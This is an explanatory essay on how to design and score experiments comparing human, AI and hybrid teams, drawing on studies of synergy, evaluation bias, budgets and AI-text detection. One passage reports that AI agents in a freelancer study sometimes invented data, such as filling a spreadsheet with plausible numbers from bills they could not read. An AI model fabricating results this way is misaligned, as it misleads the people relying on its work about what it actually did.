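A panel can rank two arms correctly without forecasting each piece of work well. Suppose panel scores have a correlation of 0.3 with sales, and human-only campaigns outsell AI-only ones by 0.5 standard deviations. A campaign whose sales are one standard deviation higher then scores 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. If the panel treats both arms alike, the gap of 0.5 in sales becomes a gap of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in scores.

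That gap is small, and with one campaign from each arm, chance would swamp it. But chance errors shrink as the panel judges more campaigns, and the 0.15 does not. If the scores follow a bell curve, then with n independent campaigns in each arm the probability that the better arm gets the higher average is

P(right arm wins) = Φ(r × d × √(n/2))

where r is the correlation, d is the effect size in results, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With 20 campaigns in each arm the probability is 68%, and with 500 it is 99%. Measuring sales directly would do the same job with far fewer campaigns. At a correlation of 0.3, the panel needs about eleven times as many (1 divided by 0.3 squared).

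A correlation of 0.3 may also understate the judges' skill. If luck and budget caused three quarters of the variation in sales, even a perfect judge of quality would reach a correlation of only 0.5.

All this assumes that the panel treats the two arms alike. Suppose instead that the AI-only campaigns look better than they perform, and the panel scores them 0.25 standard deviations too high as a result. The human-only arm is still better by 0.15, but on average the panel scores it 0.10 lower. The last column of the table gives the chance that the panel still picks the human-only arm.

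| Campaigns in each arm | Sales measured directly | Panel that treats both arms alike | Panel that overrates the AI-only arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 68% | 38% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86% | 24% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% | 6% |

Adding campaigns makes the right verdict more likely if the panel is even-handed, but makes the wrong verdict more certain if the panel's bias exceeds r × d, which is only 0.15 here. The weaker the panel's correlation with results, the less bias it takes to reverse the verdict.

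The Stanford study shows that this kind of bias can be large. Once people had carried out the ideas, the AI's lost 1.83 points more on effectiveness than the human ones did. Individual reviewers' scores for the finished projects had a standard deviation of about 2, so the early reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas, relative to the human ideas, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. That is six times the largest bias allowable in the example. The advertising experiment showed no such bias, since the arms tied with both the raters and the audience. Whether the bias occurs seems to depend on the task and perhaps on the AI system, so an experimenter cannot assume either way.

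She can check the panel's scores without putting every entry to use. After the panel scores everything, she draws entries from each arm across the whole range of scores, puts those to use and records the results. If the AI-only entries do worse than human-only entries with the same scores, the panel overrates the AI-only entries, and she can correct for the difference. Ju and Aral chose their advertisements in much this way, dividing each arm's entries into ten bands by how likely raters were to click and sampling evenly from the bands. The method works only when many entries can be tried out. A company puts only one strategy to use, so she would have to guess the size of the bias.

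## What a hybrid team should have to beat

After choosing how to score the work, an experimenter has to decide whose score the hybrid team must beat. Some researchers test for augmentation and others for synergy, and the same results can pass one test and fail the other.

Let H, AI and HAI stand for the average scores of the human-only, AI-only and hybrid arms. Then

augmentation = HAI − H

synergy = HAI − max(H, AI)

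where max(H, AI) is the larger of the two.

Synergy can never exceed augmentation, because max(H, AI) is never smaller than H. The two measures are equal unless AI alone does better than people alone, in which case synergy is smaller by the AI's lead. The choice of baseline therefore matters only on those tasks, and their number grows as AI improves.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments, illustrate the difference with a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. Some participants in that study had to spot fake hotel reviews, and others had to classify images of birds. The AI system was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds, and people who could see the AI's prediction were right on 69% and 90%. In percentage points:

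Hotel reviews: augmentation = 69 − 55 = 14, synergy = 69 − 73 = −4

Bird images: augmentation = 90 − 81 = 9, synergy = 90 − 81 = 9

On the reviews, the AI helped people a great deal, but the AI alone would have done better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it. That skill mattered in almost all the systems they reviewed, because in more than 95% of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Both of these tasks have an answer key, but the subtraction works the same way when a panel gives the scores.

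### The case for the better member

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that when people talk about the potential of human-AI systems, they assume the combination should do better than either part, since otherwise they would use the better part alone. An employer who knew only that hotel reviewers gained 14 points from AI would probably keep the arrangement, unaware that AI alone would have scored 4 points higher without the expense of paying reviewers.

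Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, apply the same reasoning to organisations that already use a hybrid team, arguing that the team is worth keeping only if it beats both the people alone and the AI alone. To find out whether a team can pass one comparison and fail the other in practice, they reanalysed two medical studies, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, in which clinicians had assessed the same cases with and without AI. The data covered six settings and 8,723 assessments. In all six settings, clinicians scored higher on average with AI than without it, although two of the gains were small enough to be chance. Clinicians with AI also scored lower than the AI alone in every setting, and testing only for augmentation would have missed this.

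On one coding benchmark, the AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with the AI solved 31.11%. An AI that scores poorly alone can therefore still help a team.

The better-member standard comes from research on human groups. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed that

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

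Potential productivity is what a group would achieve if it always made the best use of what its members know and can do. Process loss is the part of this it loses through poor coordination or lack of effort, for example when the one member who knows the answer fails to persuade the others. James Larson, in *In Search of Synergy in Small Group Performance*, later distinguished weak synergy, where a group beats its typical member, from strong synergy, where it beats its best one. Weak synergy is easier to achieve, since a group with one expert can do so by copying her. Vaccaro and colleagues modelled their definition of synergy on the strong kind.

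Steiner's equation helps to explain the two worked cases. If the people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on about 88% of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95% of the bird images (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). These figures are the teams' potential, the accuracy they would reach if they always picked the right answer when either member had it. By this estimate, the bird team fell about 5 points short of its potential and still beat both members. The hotel team fell about 19 points short, and because its potential was only 15 points above the AI's accuracy, it did worse than the AI alone.

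Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied yes-or-no predictions by team members whose stated probabilities are accurate on average. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, they proved that any fixed rule for combining these predictions will sometimes do worse than the worst member, unless it in effect always follows the same member, except when another is completely certain. A team that wants to do better than following one member therefore needs evidence of when each member tends to be right.

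A reviewer of the paper by Vaccaro and colleagues gave another reason to reserve the word "synergy" for the higher standard. An earlier draft treated augmentation as a form of weak synergy, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The reviewer replied that people would then also have synergy with Google, Word and Photoshop, which all help their users, and that synergy should benefit both sides. The researchers changed the term to "human augmentation".

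### The case for people without AI

Many organisations cannot or will not use AI alone, however well it scores. A hospital needs a clinician who is responsible for the diagnosis, and an advertising agency needs someone to answer for a misleading claim. These organisations are choosing between their staff with AI and their staff without it, so a hybrid team that scores below AI alone may still be their best option.

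Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and where an AI system's behaviour does not match human values. One reviewer had pressed them on this point, writing that algorithms can already beat people on average at predicting who will break bail and at reading X-rays. In the reviewer's view, people stay involved because they worry about rare errors, and even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. The reviewer expected that hybrid teams would rarely beat the better member on average as AI improved, but did not think this would end human-AI collaboration. Another reviewer added that a high score can conflict with human values. For example, pollution fell during COVID-19 lockdowns, but few people would want lockdowns as a climate policy.

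Rare errors are a good reason to keep people involved, but they affect what the experimenter should measure more than which arm the hybrid team must beat. Suppose an AI-only campaign earns £100,000 on average and a hybrid one £98,000. One in 100 AI-only campaigns also makes a false claim that costs £500,000 to put right, and human checking cuts this to one in 1,000. After those costs, the AI-only campaigns average £95,000 and the hybrid ones £97,500, so the hybrid team beats its better member. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures like this, which include the expected cost of errors. But a small experiment will usually miss such errors. With 30 AI-only campaigns, there is a 74% chance that none contains the one-in-100 mistake.

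The legal argument rules out AI alone, but a hybrid team can still be compared with more than just people working without AI. If the law requires a person to approve the work, an organisation can have one employee read the AI's draft, correct anything dangerous and sign it. That costs much less than a team that works with AI from start to finish, so a hybrid team that does no better than a single reviewer is hard to justify. An experimenter advising such an organisation could add this arrangement as a separate arm.

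On some tasks, the better-member baseline does not exist. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, which they note excludes tasks that people or AI can do only with the other's help. For those tasks, an experimenter has to use whichever baseline she can measure.

### The experiment at Procter & Gamble

A large field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble shows what researchers can learn by comparing hybrid teams only with people. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), published in *Organization Science*, reports on 791 employees who took part in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Each person or team developed a solution to a real problem in their own part of the business, such as a new product, package or way to sell in shops.

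The researchers randomly assigned people to four arms. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial employee and one from research and development. Half of the individuals and about half of the pairs could use an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and received an hour of training on it. Participants did not know that other arms existed and competed for recognition only within their own arm, so they had no reason to feel outmatched by rivals with better tools.

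Experts with backgrounds in business and technology scored each solution from 1 to 10 without knowing who had made it or under what conditions. Solutions received more than three evaluations on average. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average for individuals without AI, and the share of solutions in the top tenth of all submissions.

| Arm | Solutions | Quality | In the top tenth |
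|---|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Individual with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

AI clearly augmented individuals, whose solutions improved by 0.37. The evidence for pairs is weaker, because they improved by only 0.15, and a gain that large would turn up about one time in four even if AI had no effect on them. Pairs with AI produced solutions in the top tenth significantly more often than individuals without AI, but their lead over pairs without AI on this measure could also be due to chance.

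These figures show that "people without AI" can mean more than one baseline. An individual with AI beat an individual without it by 0.37, but beat a pair without it by only 0.13. The researchers infer that AI did part of a second colleague's job, which is why they call it a teammate. The larger figure would mislead a company that normally gives such work to pairs.

The researchers use the phrase "unique synergy" between human collaboration and AI to describe the extra top-tenth solutions from pairs with AI. But the experiment had no AI-only arm, so nobody can tell from the data whether those pairs beat what GPT-4 would have produced by itself.

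The way people used the tool gives mixed evidence on whether they added anything to the AI's work. Many participants submitted solutions in which the AI had written more than three quarters of the sentences, although some kept none of its text. The heavy users' entries may have been close to what the AI would have submitted without them. But everyone first generated five ideas and chose one to develop. Participants with AI chose their best idea about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and the 20% expected from picking at random. People may therefore have added something by choosing.

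Solutions made with AI were also about 500 words longer than those by individuals without it, which averaged 381 words. Judges may reward length, as Kornish and Jones found for descriptions of ideas. The researchers answer that longer solutions did not score higher among participants without AI, and that AI had already improved the five initial ideas. The second reply is stronger, because few people without AI are likely to have written nearly 900 words, so the first can't show how judges respond to solutions that long.

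An institute at Harvard Business School that received money from Procter & Gamble partly funded the research, and one of the researchers had earlier been a paid consultant to the company. The researchers registered their main questions and analysis before collecting any data, which limits how far these ties could have shaped the results.

### A bias against the hybrid team

Researchers who prefer the better-member baseline often use the same scores to decide which member is better and to test the hybrid team. Vaccaro and colleagues define the baseline in each experiment as the human alone or the AI alone, whichever "performs better, on average". Using the same scores for both purposes puts the hybrid team at a disadvantage.

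Suppose the human-only, AI-only and hybrid arms are all equally good. Each arm's average score will still differ a little from its true value, because some teams happen to do better or worse than usual. If the researcher uses the higher of the human-only and AI-only averages as the baseline, the baseline tends to be too high, because the higher average is more likely to be the one raised by chance. The hybrid average isn't picked from two in this way, so on average the hybrid arm looks worse than the baseline even though it is equally good.

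The size of the disadvantage follows from a short calculation. Call the two single-member averages a and b. The higher of any two numbers is their midpoint plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

On average, the midpoint equals the true score, so the whole overshoot comes from half the distance between a and b. An arm's average is typically off by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of teams. If the scores follow a bell curve, so does a − b, with a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. Its average distance from 0 is about 0.80 of that standard deviation, or 1.13 standard errors. The higher of the two averages overshoots by half of this, about 0.56 standard errors.

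With 30 teams in each arm, the standard error is 1/√30, or about 0.18 standard deviations, and the overshoot is 0.56 × 0.18, or about 0.10. A hybrid team that is as good as both of its members therefore appears, on average, 0.10 standard deviations worse than whichever member scored higher. The overshoot shrinks when one member is really better, because chance then seldom changes which arm scores higher. The table gives the overshoot in standard deviations.

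| Teams in each arm | Members equally good | One member better by 0.2 | One member better by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.030 |
| 30 | 0.103 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The bias also raises the rate of false alarms. If all three arms are equal, a researcher who tests at the 5% significance level whether the hybrid team is worse than the apparent better member will wrongly find a shortfall about 9% of the time. Because the bias works against the hybrid team, it makes a finding of synergy more convincing and a small shortfall less convincing. Vaccaro and colleagues report an average shortfall of 0.23, though the bias would account for little of it wherever one member was clearly ahead.

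None of the four reviewers whose reports Nature Human Behaviour published raised this objection. One mentioned "selection bias", but meant that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well. Vaccaro and colleagues tested their conclusions by removing outliers and by leaving out one experiment at a time. These checks can't reveal the bias behind this objection, because it pushes every comparison in the same direction.

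### Two remedies

Statisticians call this kind of overshoot the winner's curse. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied it in business experiments, where a company tries several versions of something and adopts the one that scores best. They simulated thousands of two-arm experiments to compare several corrections.

The simplest correction is to split the data. With 30 teams in each arm, the researcher uses 15 human-only and 15 AI-only teams to decide whether humans or AI do better. She then compares the hybrid team with the other 15 teams from the better arm. Their results played no part in the choice, so the choice does not inflate their average. Cross-fitting repeats the procedure with the two halves swapped and averages the results, which wastes less data.

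However, splitting can also make the baseline too low, because with only 15 teams in each arm to go on, the researcher will more often pick the wrong member. If one member is truly better by 0.2, she will pick the wrong one about 29% of the time. This makes the hybrid team look better than it is by 0.06 on average (0.29 × 0.2), which is more than the overshoot of 0.03 that she was trying to remove.

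The simulations by Berman and colleagues fit this pattern. Cross-fitting gave the least bias when the two arms were equal, and the uncorrected average did best when they differed by 0.8. For differences in between, bootstrap correction, which redraws the data at random many times to estimate the size of the overshoot, gave the best estimate of the truly better arm. They conclude that no method is best in every case. An experimenter who can't guess how far apart the members are therefore can't safely choose among these corrections.

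She can avoid the problem by not choosing a better member. Khosravi and Huo test the hybrid team against the human-only arm and, separately, against the AI-only arm, and claim that it beats both only if it passes both tests. Each test can keep the usual 5% threshold. Researchers who run two tests normally have to make each one stricter, because a false result in at least one of them is more likely, but here a false claim requires passing both. If the hybrid team is really no better than one of its members, it passes the test against that member at most 5% of the time.

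Claiming that a hybrid team falls short of its better member does require stricter tests. The team falls short if it does worse than either member, so a researcher who tests for both shortfalls could find one by chance in either test. She can correct for this by allowing a 2.5% risk of error in each test instead of 5%. Failing to show that the team beats both members does not show that it falls short, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a real lead.

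Passing two tests takes more data than passing one. If the hybrid team truly leads each member by 0.5 standard deviations, it needs about 50 teams in each arm for an 80% chance of passing a single test, and about 69 for an 80% chance of passing both. Testing both lets the researcher report two separate differences, and an organisation that can't use AI alone can rely on the difference between the hybrid team and people without AI.

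The cost is higher for an organisation that already uses a hybrid team, because it sees only that team's results and has to pay for some of the work to be done again by people or AI alone. Khosravi and Huo devised a rule for spending a fixed budget on these repeats, which spends more on whichever comparison, with people or with AI, is harder to settle. In simulations where the hybrid team was in fact better than both, but only narrowly better than one, the rule led to the right conclusion 77% of the time, compared with 65% for a standard method with the same budget. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the standard method did better, at 44% compared with 39%.

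## Giving human, AI and hybrid teams equal conditions

The human or AI score that a hybrid team has to beat depends on the conditions the experimenter set. The same human team will usually write a better holiday campaign in a month than in an afternoon, and the same AI system will usually submit a better one if it can make fifty drafts and choose among them. Researchers agree that conditions should be equal but disagree on whether to equalise time, cost or the number of attempts, and some would rather let each side work at its best.

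### Equal time

A shared deadline is the simplest rule. Clients set deadlines anyway, and nobody has to put a price on an hour of computing.

The time limit can decide the winner because people and AI systems progress at different speeds. *PaperBench* (2025) had AI agents and eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning try to replicate research papers. OpenAI's o1 led in the early hours, when people were perhaps still digesting the paper, but people took the lead after 24 hours.

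AI systems differ from one another in the same way. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific tasks, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable had solved 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. These figures come from one-hour runs, and an agent with a ten-minute limit might have worked differently. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, therefore recommends telling both people and AI agents their budget and the scoring rule in advance.

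A deadline also doesn't determine how a fast competitor uses its spare time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts needed an average of 404 minutes for the *GDPval* tasks that other professionals graded. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, finishing in about four and a half minutes. It could then stop or make another 89 attempts before the experts finished.

### Equal cost

An employer choosing between a human team and an AI system cares what each achieves for the money, and wages and computing can both be measured in money. METR (2026) used this idea to define an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than people do. METR tried the measure on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and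 the agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The best agents would probably have beaten people if each side had $1,000, but lost if each had $10,000.

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a reason for this pattern. Agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all, so extra spending on them soon stops helping.

Some newer AI systems win even when the budget is large. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 experts and 20 AI models the same 40 hours of computing time and 120 hours of elapsed time to work on eight AI research problems. An AI coding agent carried out everyone's experiments, so the comparison tested how well each side chose which experiments to run. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for human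 runs, so an equal-cost rule would have allowed it 32 runs for each human one.

The result also depends on which costs count. In *GDPval*, an expert's work cost $361 in wages and GPT-5's cost 474 times less, or about 76 cents. But an expert needed 109 minutes, costing $86, to check each piece of AI work, and graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human's only 39% of the time. If an expert redoes the work whenever the AI's falls short, the average cost is

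0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307

which is only 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do everything. For the price of one expert's work, a company could buy 474 unchecked drafts or about four checked ones.

Unequal budgets can exaggerate either side's lead. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI agent that planned chemistry experiments raised a reaction's yield to 58.8% in 23 experiments, while a human-directed campaign reached 70.9% in 50. At equal spending on consumables, the human-directed campaign had reached only 63.9%, so its lead fell from 12 percentage points to 5.

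### One attempt each, or each side at its best

Limiting each team to one attempt stops a team from winning through volume alone, and it matches how advertising pitches work, where each agency presents one campaign. But an attempt is hard to define, because a copywriter may discard thirty slogans before submitting one, while an AI system may submit the first one it generates.

Some argue that each side should be tested at its best, because beating a weak opponent proves little. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, notes that people without enough time, suitable tools and good incentives set an artificially low baseline, which makes the AI look stronger than it is. The standard therefore asks evaluators to report how long people had and what resources they could use.

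This rule doesn't specify how large a budget an arm needs to do its "best". A common answer is to keep raising the budget until the arm's score stops improving, but METR points out that some scores never level off. The rule can also credit a method for gains that came from a larger budget. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites web agents with extra memory and skill modules that rarely beat a plain agent once both used the same amount of computing.

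Experimenters with enough resources should test each type of team under several limits on time and spending, and report all the results. A client with a fixed deadline or a fixed budget can then find the comparison that applies to them.

### What several attempts are worth

Suppose an arm makes n drafts of equal average quality, their scores follow a bell curve, and someone always submits the best. The chance that all n drafts fall below a level x is Φ(x)^n, where Φ is again the share of the bell curve below x. The expected score of the best draft, in standard deviations above the average draft, is then

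E(n) = ∫ x · n · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. One draft gains nothing, and more drafts gain a good deal.

| Drafts | Expected best | Expected score if the picker's judgment correlates 0.5 with quality | Chance that the best beats one equally good rival draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 83% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 95% |

The figures in the last column don't depend on assuming a bell curve. If six drafts are equally good on average, each has a one-in-six chance of being the best, so the single rival draft beats the other five one time in six.

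These gains are large compared with the differences experimenters look for. At Procter & Gamble, access to AI improved individuals' solutions by 0.37 standard deviations, a third of the gain from always picking the best of five drafts.

The picker's judgment matters as much as the number of drafts. Suppose a human team produces one campaign that is 1.0 standard deviation better than the average AI draft. On average, it would lead a single AI draft by 1.0 and trail the best of 20 by 0.87. If the picker's judgment correlates only 0.5 with the panel's, the gain from choosing among 20 drafts halves, and the human team leads by 0.07. The 474 unchecked drafts from *GDPval* would give the AI no advantage over a single draft, because nobody has chosen among them.

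Choosing the best draft also helps less when the drafts resemble one another. If half the variance in quality comes from something all of a system's drafts share, such as a misreading of the brief, choosing among them cannot fix it. The other half has a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71, so choosing the best of 20 drafts gains an average of 1.32 standard deviations instead of 1.87.

Researchers sometimes report the best of several runs as if a user would get it. On one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), AI agents averaged 30.75, while the best of three runs scored 80.4. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) credited an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, with an expert's wages for each *GDPval* task on which an AI judge found its work at least as good as the expert's. The model earned an average of $74.19 per task with one attempt, and $93.42 with four attempts, any one of which could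 succeed. A company would get the extra $19 only if it could tell which attempt had succeeded.

Comparing one side's best result with the other's average also biases the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt on each problem with the average of six AI runs. With three equally good experts to a problem, the best would be about 0.85 standard deviations above their average, so this method favoured people, which makes the AI's win more convincing. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business, compared each human attempt with the average of three successful AI attempts, which favours the AI because it leaves out failures.

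### The top idea out of thousands

The same arithmetic applies to the best idea in a large collection. Suppose 300 human ideas and 3,000 AI ideas come from the same bell curve, so neither side is better. The best human idea will be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average and the best AI idea about 3.5. Since each of the 3,300 ideas is equally likely to be the best, an AI idea will win ten times in eleven. Hu and colleagues ran an even more lopsided contest.

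To remove the advantage, the experimenter can draw 300 AI ideas at random, record the score of the best, repeat this many times and average the scores. Producing 3,000 ideas easily is a real strength of AI, but if she wants the comparison to reflect it, she should also count the time the AI arm needs to find its best idea. At two minutes an idea, a person would take 100 hours to read all 3,000.

### Who works in the human arm, and with which tools

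Human participants vary widely in skill and pay from study to study. The fundraising contest used well-paid professionals. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of reading before the contest began. Other researchers use students or volunteers for an hour. A "human" score from one of these groups is a poor guide to how the others would score.

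In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hired 48 freelancers with relevant experience through the website Upwork. They gave the freelancers 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, with three people per task. Four AI agent set-ups attempted the same tasks. Programs scored each result against a series of checkpoints, even for open-ended tasks such as designing a logo.

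The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. People charged $24.79 a task on average, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agent set-ups with known costs. Those costs leave out checking the work, which matters because agents sometimes invented data. One agent that could not read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers. Equal time or cost limits would have let the agents try many times, but a buyer would still have had to spot the invented data. The agents date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

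People also did things that the checkpoints could miss. Two of the three people who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's version suited only laptops.

Wang and colleagues let people in the human arm use any tools they liked, as they would at work, and 24.5% of the recorded human attempts involved AI. People who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those without it, while people who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result.

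Wang and colleagues also deliberately paired a person with an agent on a data task that the agent had failed. The person found the right files and the agent did the analysis, and they finished 68.7% faster than a person alone. Losey (2025), in *The New Stanford–Carnegie Study*, put this figure in a headline as the margin by which hybrid teams beat autonomous agents, but it is a gain in speed over a person working alone, from a single example.

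Letting people use AI can change the result of a comparison. Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had worked without AI and with others who had used Anthropic's Claude. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts' work about half as often as it did the unassisted experts' work. The two groups were different people, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap. An experimenter who wants to know what AI adds should ban it from the human-only arm, as Jaffe and Sherburn did. One who wants to know whether an AI system could replace staff who already use AI should compare it with those staff.

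Hybrid teams also need practice. Procter & Gamble's employees had an hour of training, whereas specialist prompt engineers ran the AI-only arm in the Ogilvy and Lloyds test. If novices using AI do worse than AI run by specialists, training may explain the difference.

### Prompts and human steering in the AI-only arm

The results of an AI-only arm depend on the model, its settings and the person who writes the instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, including by viewing its documents as images. The share of comparisons in which graders preferred GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDF files, disappeared. In another trial, the researchers cut the task instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data, and GPT-5 did worse. An employee might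 know such details without being told, so teams given the same brief may not have the same information.

A person can still steer the AI after it has started work. The chemistry campaign in *La Agente Óptima* took more than five days and included 69 turns by a human operator, or three for every experiment, though some may have been trivial. Restarting a crashed program leaves the ideas to the AI, but telling it that the second slogan is funnier adds human taste, as does picking the entry. By the arithmetic above, choosing among 20 drafts with a correlation of 0.5 is worth 0.93 standard deviations, enough to turn an AI-only arm into a hybrid one. The experimenter should either leave the choice to software or count the arm as hybrid, and publish a log of every human message in both cases.

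### AI pairs against human pairs

All these choices come together in an experiment by Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*. They argue that earlier studies underestimated AI by allowing it only one try. They set three problems, on improving the food in a staff cafeteria, dealing with disruptive staff parties and saving water, and asked for solutions of 50 to 100 words. Four arms produced 1,212 solutions:

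- In 100 AI pairs with different roles, one GPT-4 agent proposed a solution, and another criticised it and scored its creativity from 1 to 10. The first agent revised until the score was 10, after about four rounds.
- In 100 AI pairs with identical roles, two GPT-4 agents took turns to criticise and revise until one of them awarded a 10.
- A single GPT-4 agent gave one answer to each problem, 102 times over.
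- In 102 human pairs, people worked together in an online text chat. Luan and colleagues recruited them through a British university in December 2023 and offered £7 for a 40-minute session.

Three trained judges scored the solutions independently, then met to settle extreme disagreements. Both kinds of AI pair beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. The single AI was more creative than the human pairs on the two workplace problems and level with them on saving water. The published test statistics imply that the experimental condition accounts for 41% to 53% of the variation in novelty scores, depending on the task, but only 2% to 17% of the variation in usefulness scores. The AI pairs with different roles scored highest on usefulness for saving water, but neither kind of AI pair beat the human pairs on usefulness for staff parties.

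The chance to revise probably explains most of the AI pairs' lead over the single AI. The feedback was about creativity, which fits the larger gains in novelty. But no arm had a single agent criticise and revise its own answer, so the experiment can't show that a second agent was necessary. The AI pairs with different roles also generated ideas at a more random setting than the single AI. The setting can't explain the whole lead, since the pairs with identical roles used the single AI's setting and still beat it on novelty in every task.

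The single AI and the human pairs each submitted one answer without a target score, so they are the most closely matched in number of attempts. The single AI's lead on the two workplace problems therefore did not depend on revision. On the water-saving problem, the single AI and the human pairs tied on creativity, and the AI pairs' lead came from their extra rounds.

The human pairs had 40 minutes for three problems and a survey, or at most 13 minutes a problem, while the AI pairs could continue until they were satisfied. Luan and colleagues suggest that politeness and a tendency to settle early held people back. Typing to a stranger, low pay or a lack of expertise could equally explain the result. Testing these explanations separately would have required more experimental arms, such as people working alone, pairs talking face to face, or professionals with an hour for each problem.

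The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with several rounds of revision beat casual human pairs working in a short online chat. Luan and colleagues criticized earlier research for not giving one side the chance to do its best, and the same criticism applies to their human arm. They also had the beginnings of a hybrid arm. When uneven attendance left someone without a partner, they paired that person with an AI chatbot, then deleted the data from those pairs.

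## Can judges be kept from recognising AI work?

Even when teams work under equal conditions, a contest is not fair if the judges can tell which team made which entry. Experimenters usually try to prevent this by removing the makers' names. That works only if the judges don't recognise AI's style, and people vary greatly in their ability to recognise it.

### Who recognises AI writing

Most people are little better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to identify self-descriptions written by AI and were right 50–52% of the time. Other researchers found that training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers judging whether poems were written by AI were right 46.6% of the time, and rated the AI's poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty. Knowing the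 subject helps only a little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on recognising AI work, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

People who often use AI for writing are much better at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to identify AI-generated articles. Half the articles came from American publications and half were written by AI on the same topics. The four freelancers who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles, but also 51.7% of the human ones. The five frequent users flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. The first group was nearly as confident as the second. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of the five frequent users misclassified only one.

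The majority of the five readers were right about every article in both rounds where the researchers tried to disguise the AI writing. In one round, the researchers had an AI system paraphrase its articles. In the other, they gave OpenAI's o1-pro a guide to the clues the readers used and told it to avoid them. One reader labelled almost every article in the o1-pro round human, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer.

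Those articles came from AI systems of 2024, and newer systems may give readers fewer clues. Software can still tell their styles apart. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 name the company behind AI-written stories, news and opinion pieces. It was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked judges to score stories and guess whether a person or an AI wrote each one. Sixty people and 60 AI models wrote 431 usable stories of up to five sentences, each built around three given words. Two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing identified the source 94% of the time, and lay judges 81%. Individual lay judges were probably less accurate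 than that, because five of them rated each story and the researchers used the most common answer. If the five guessed independently, each needed to be right only about 68% of the time for the majority to reach 81%.

Even 68% is well above the coin-toss results, perhaps because these judges read many stories written to the same instructions. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. Contest judges also read dozens of answers to one brief, so repetition across entries can reveal the AI even when no single entry does. The professionals an experimenter would most like to recruit are also increasingly likely to use AI every day.
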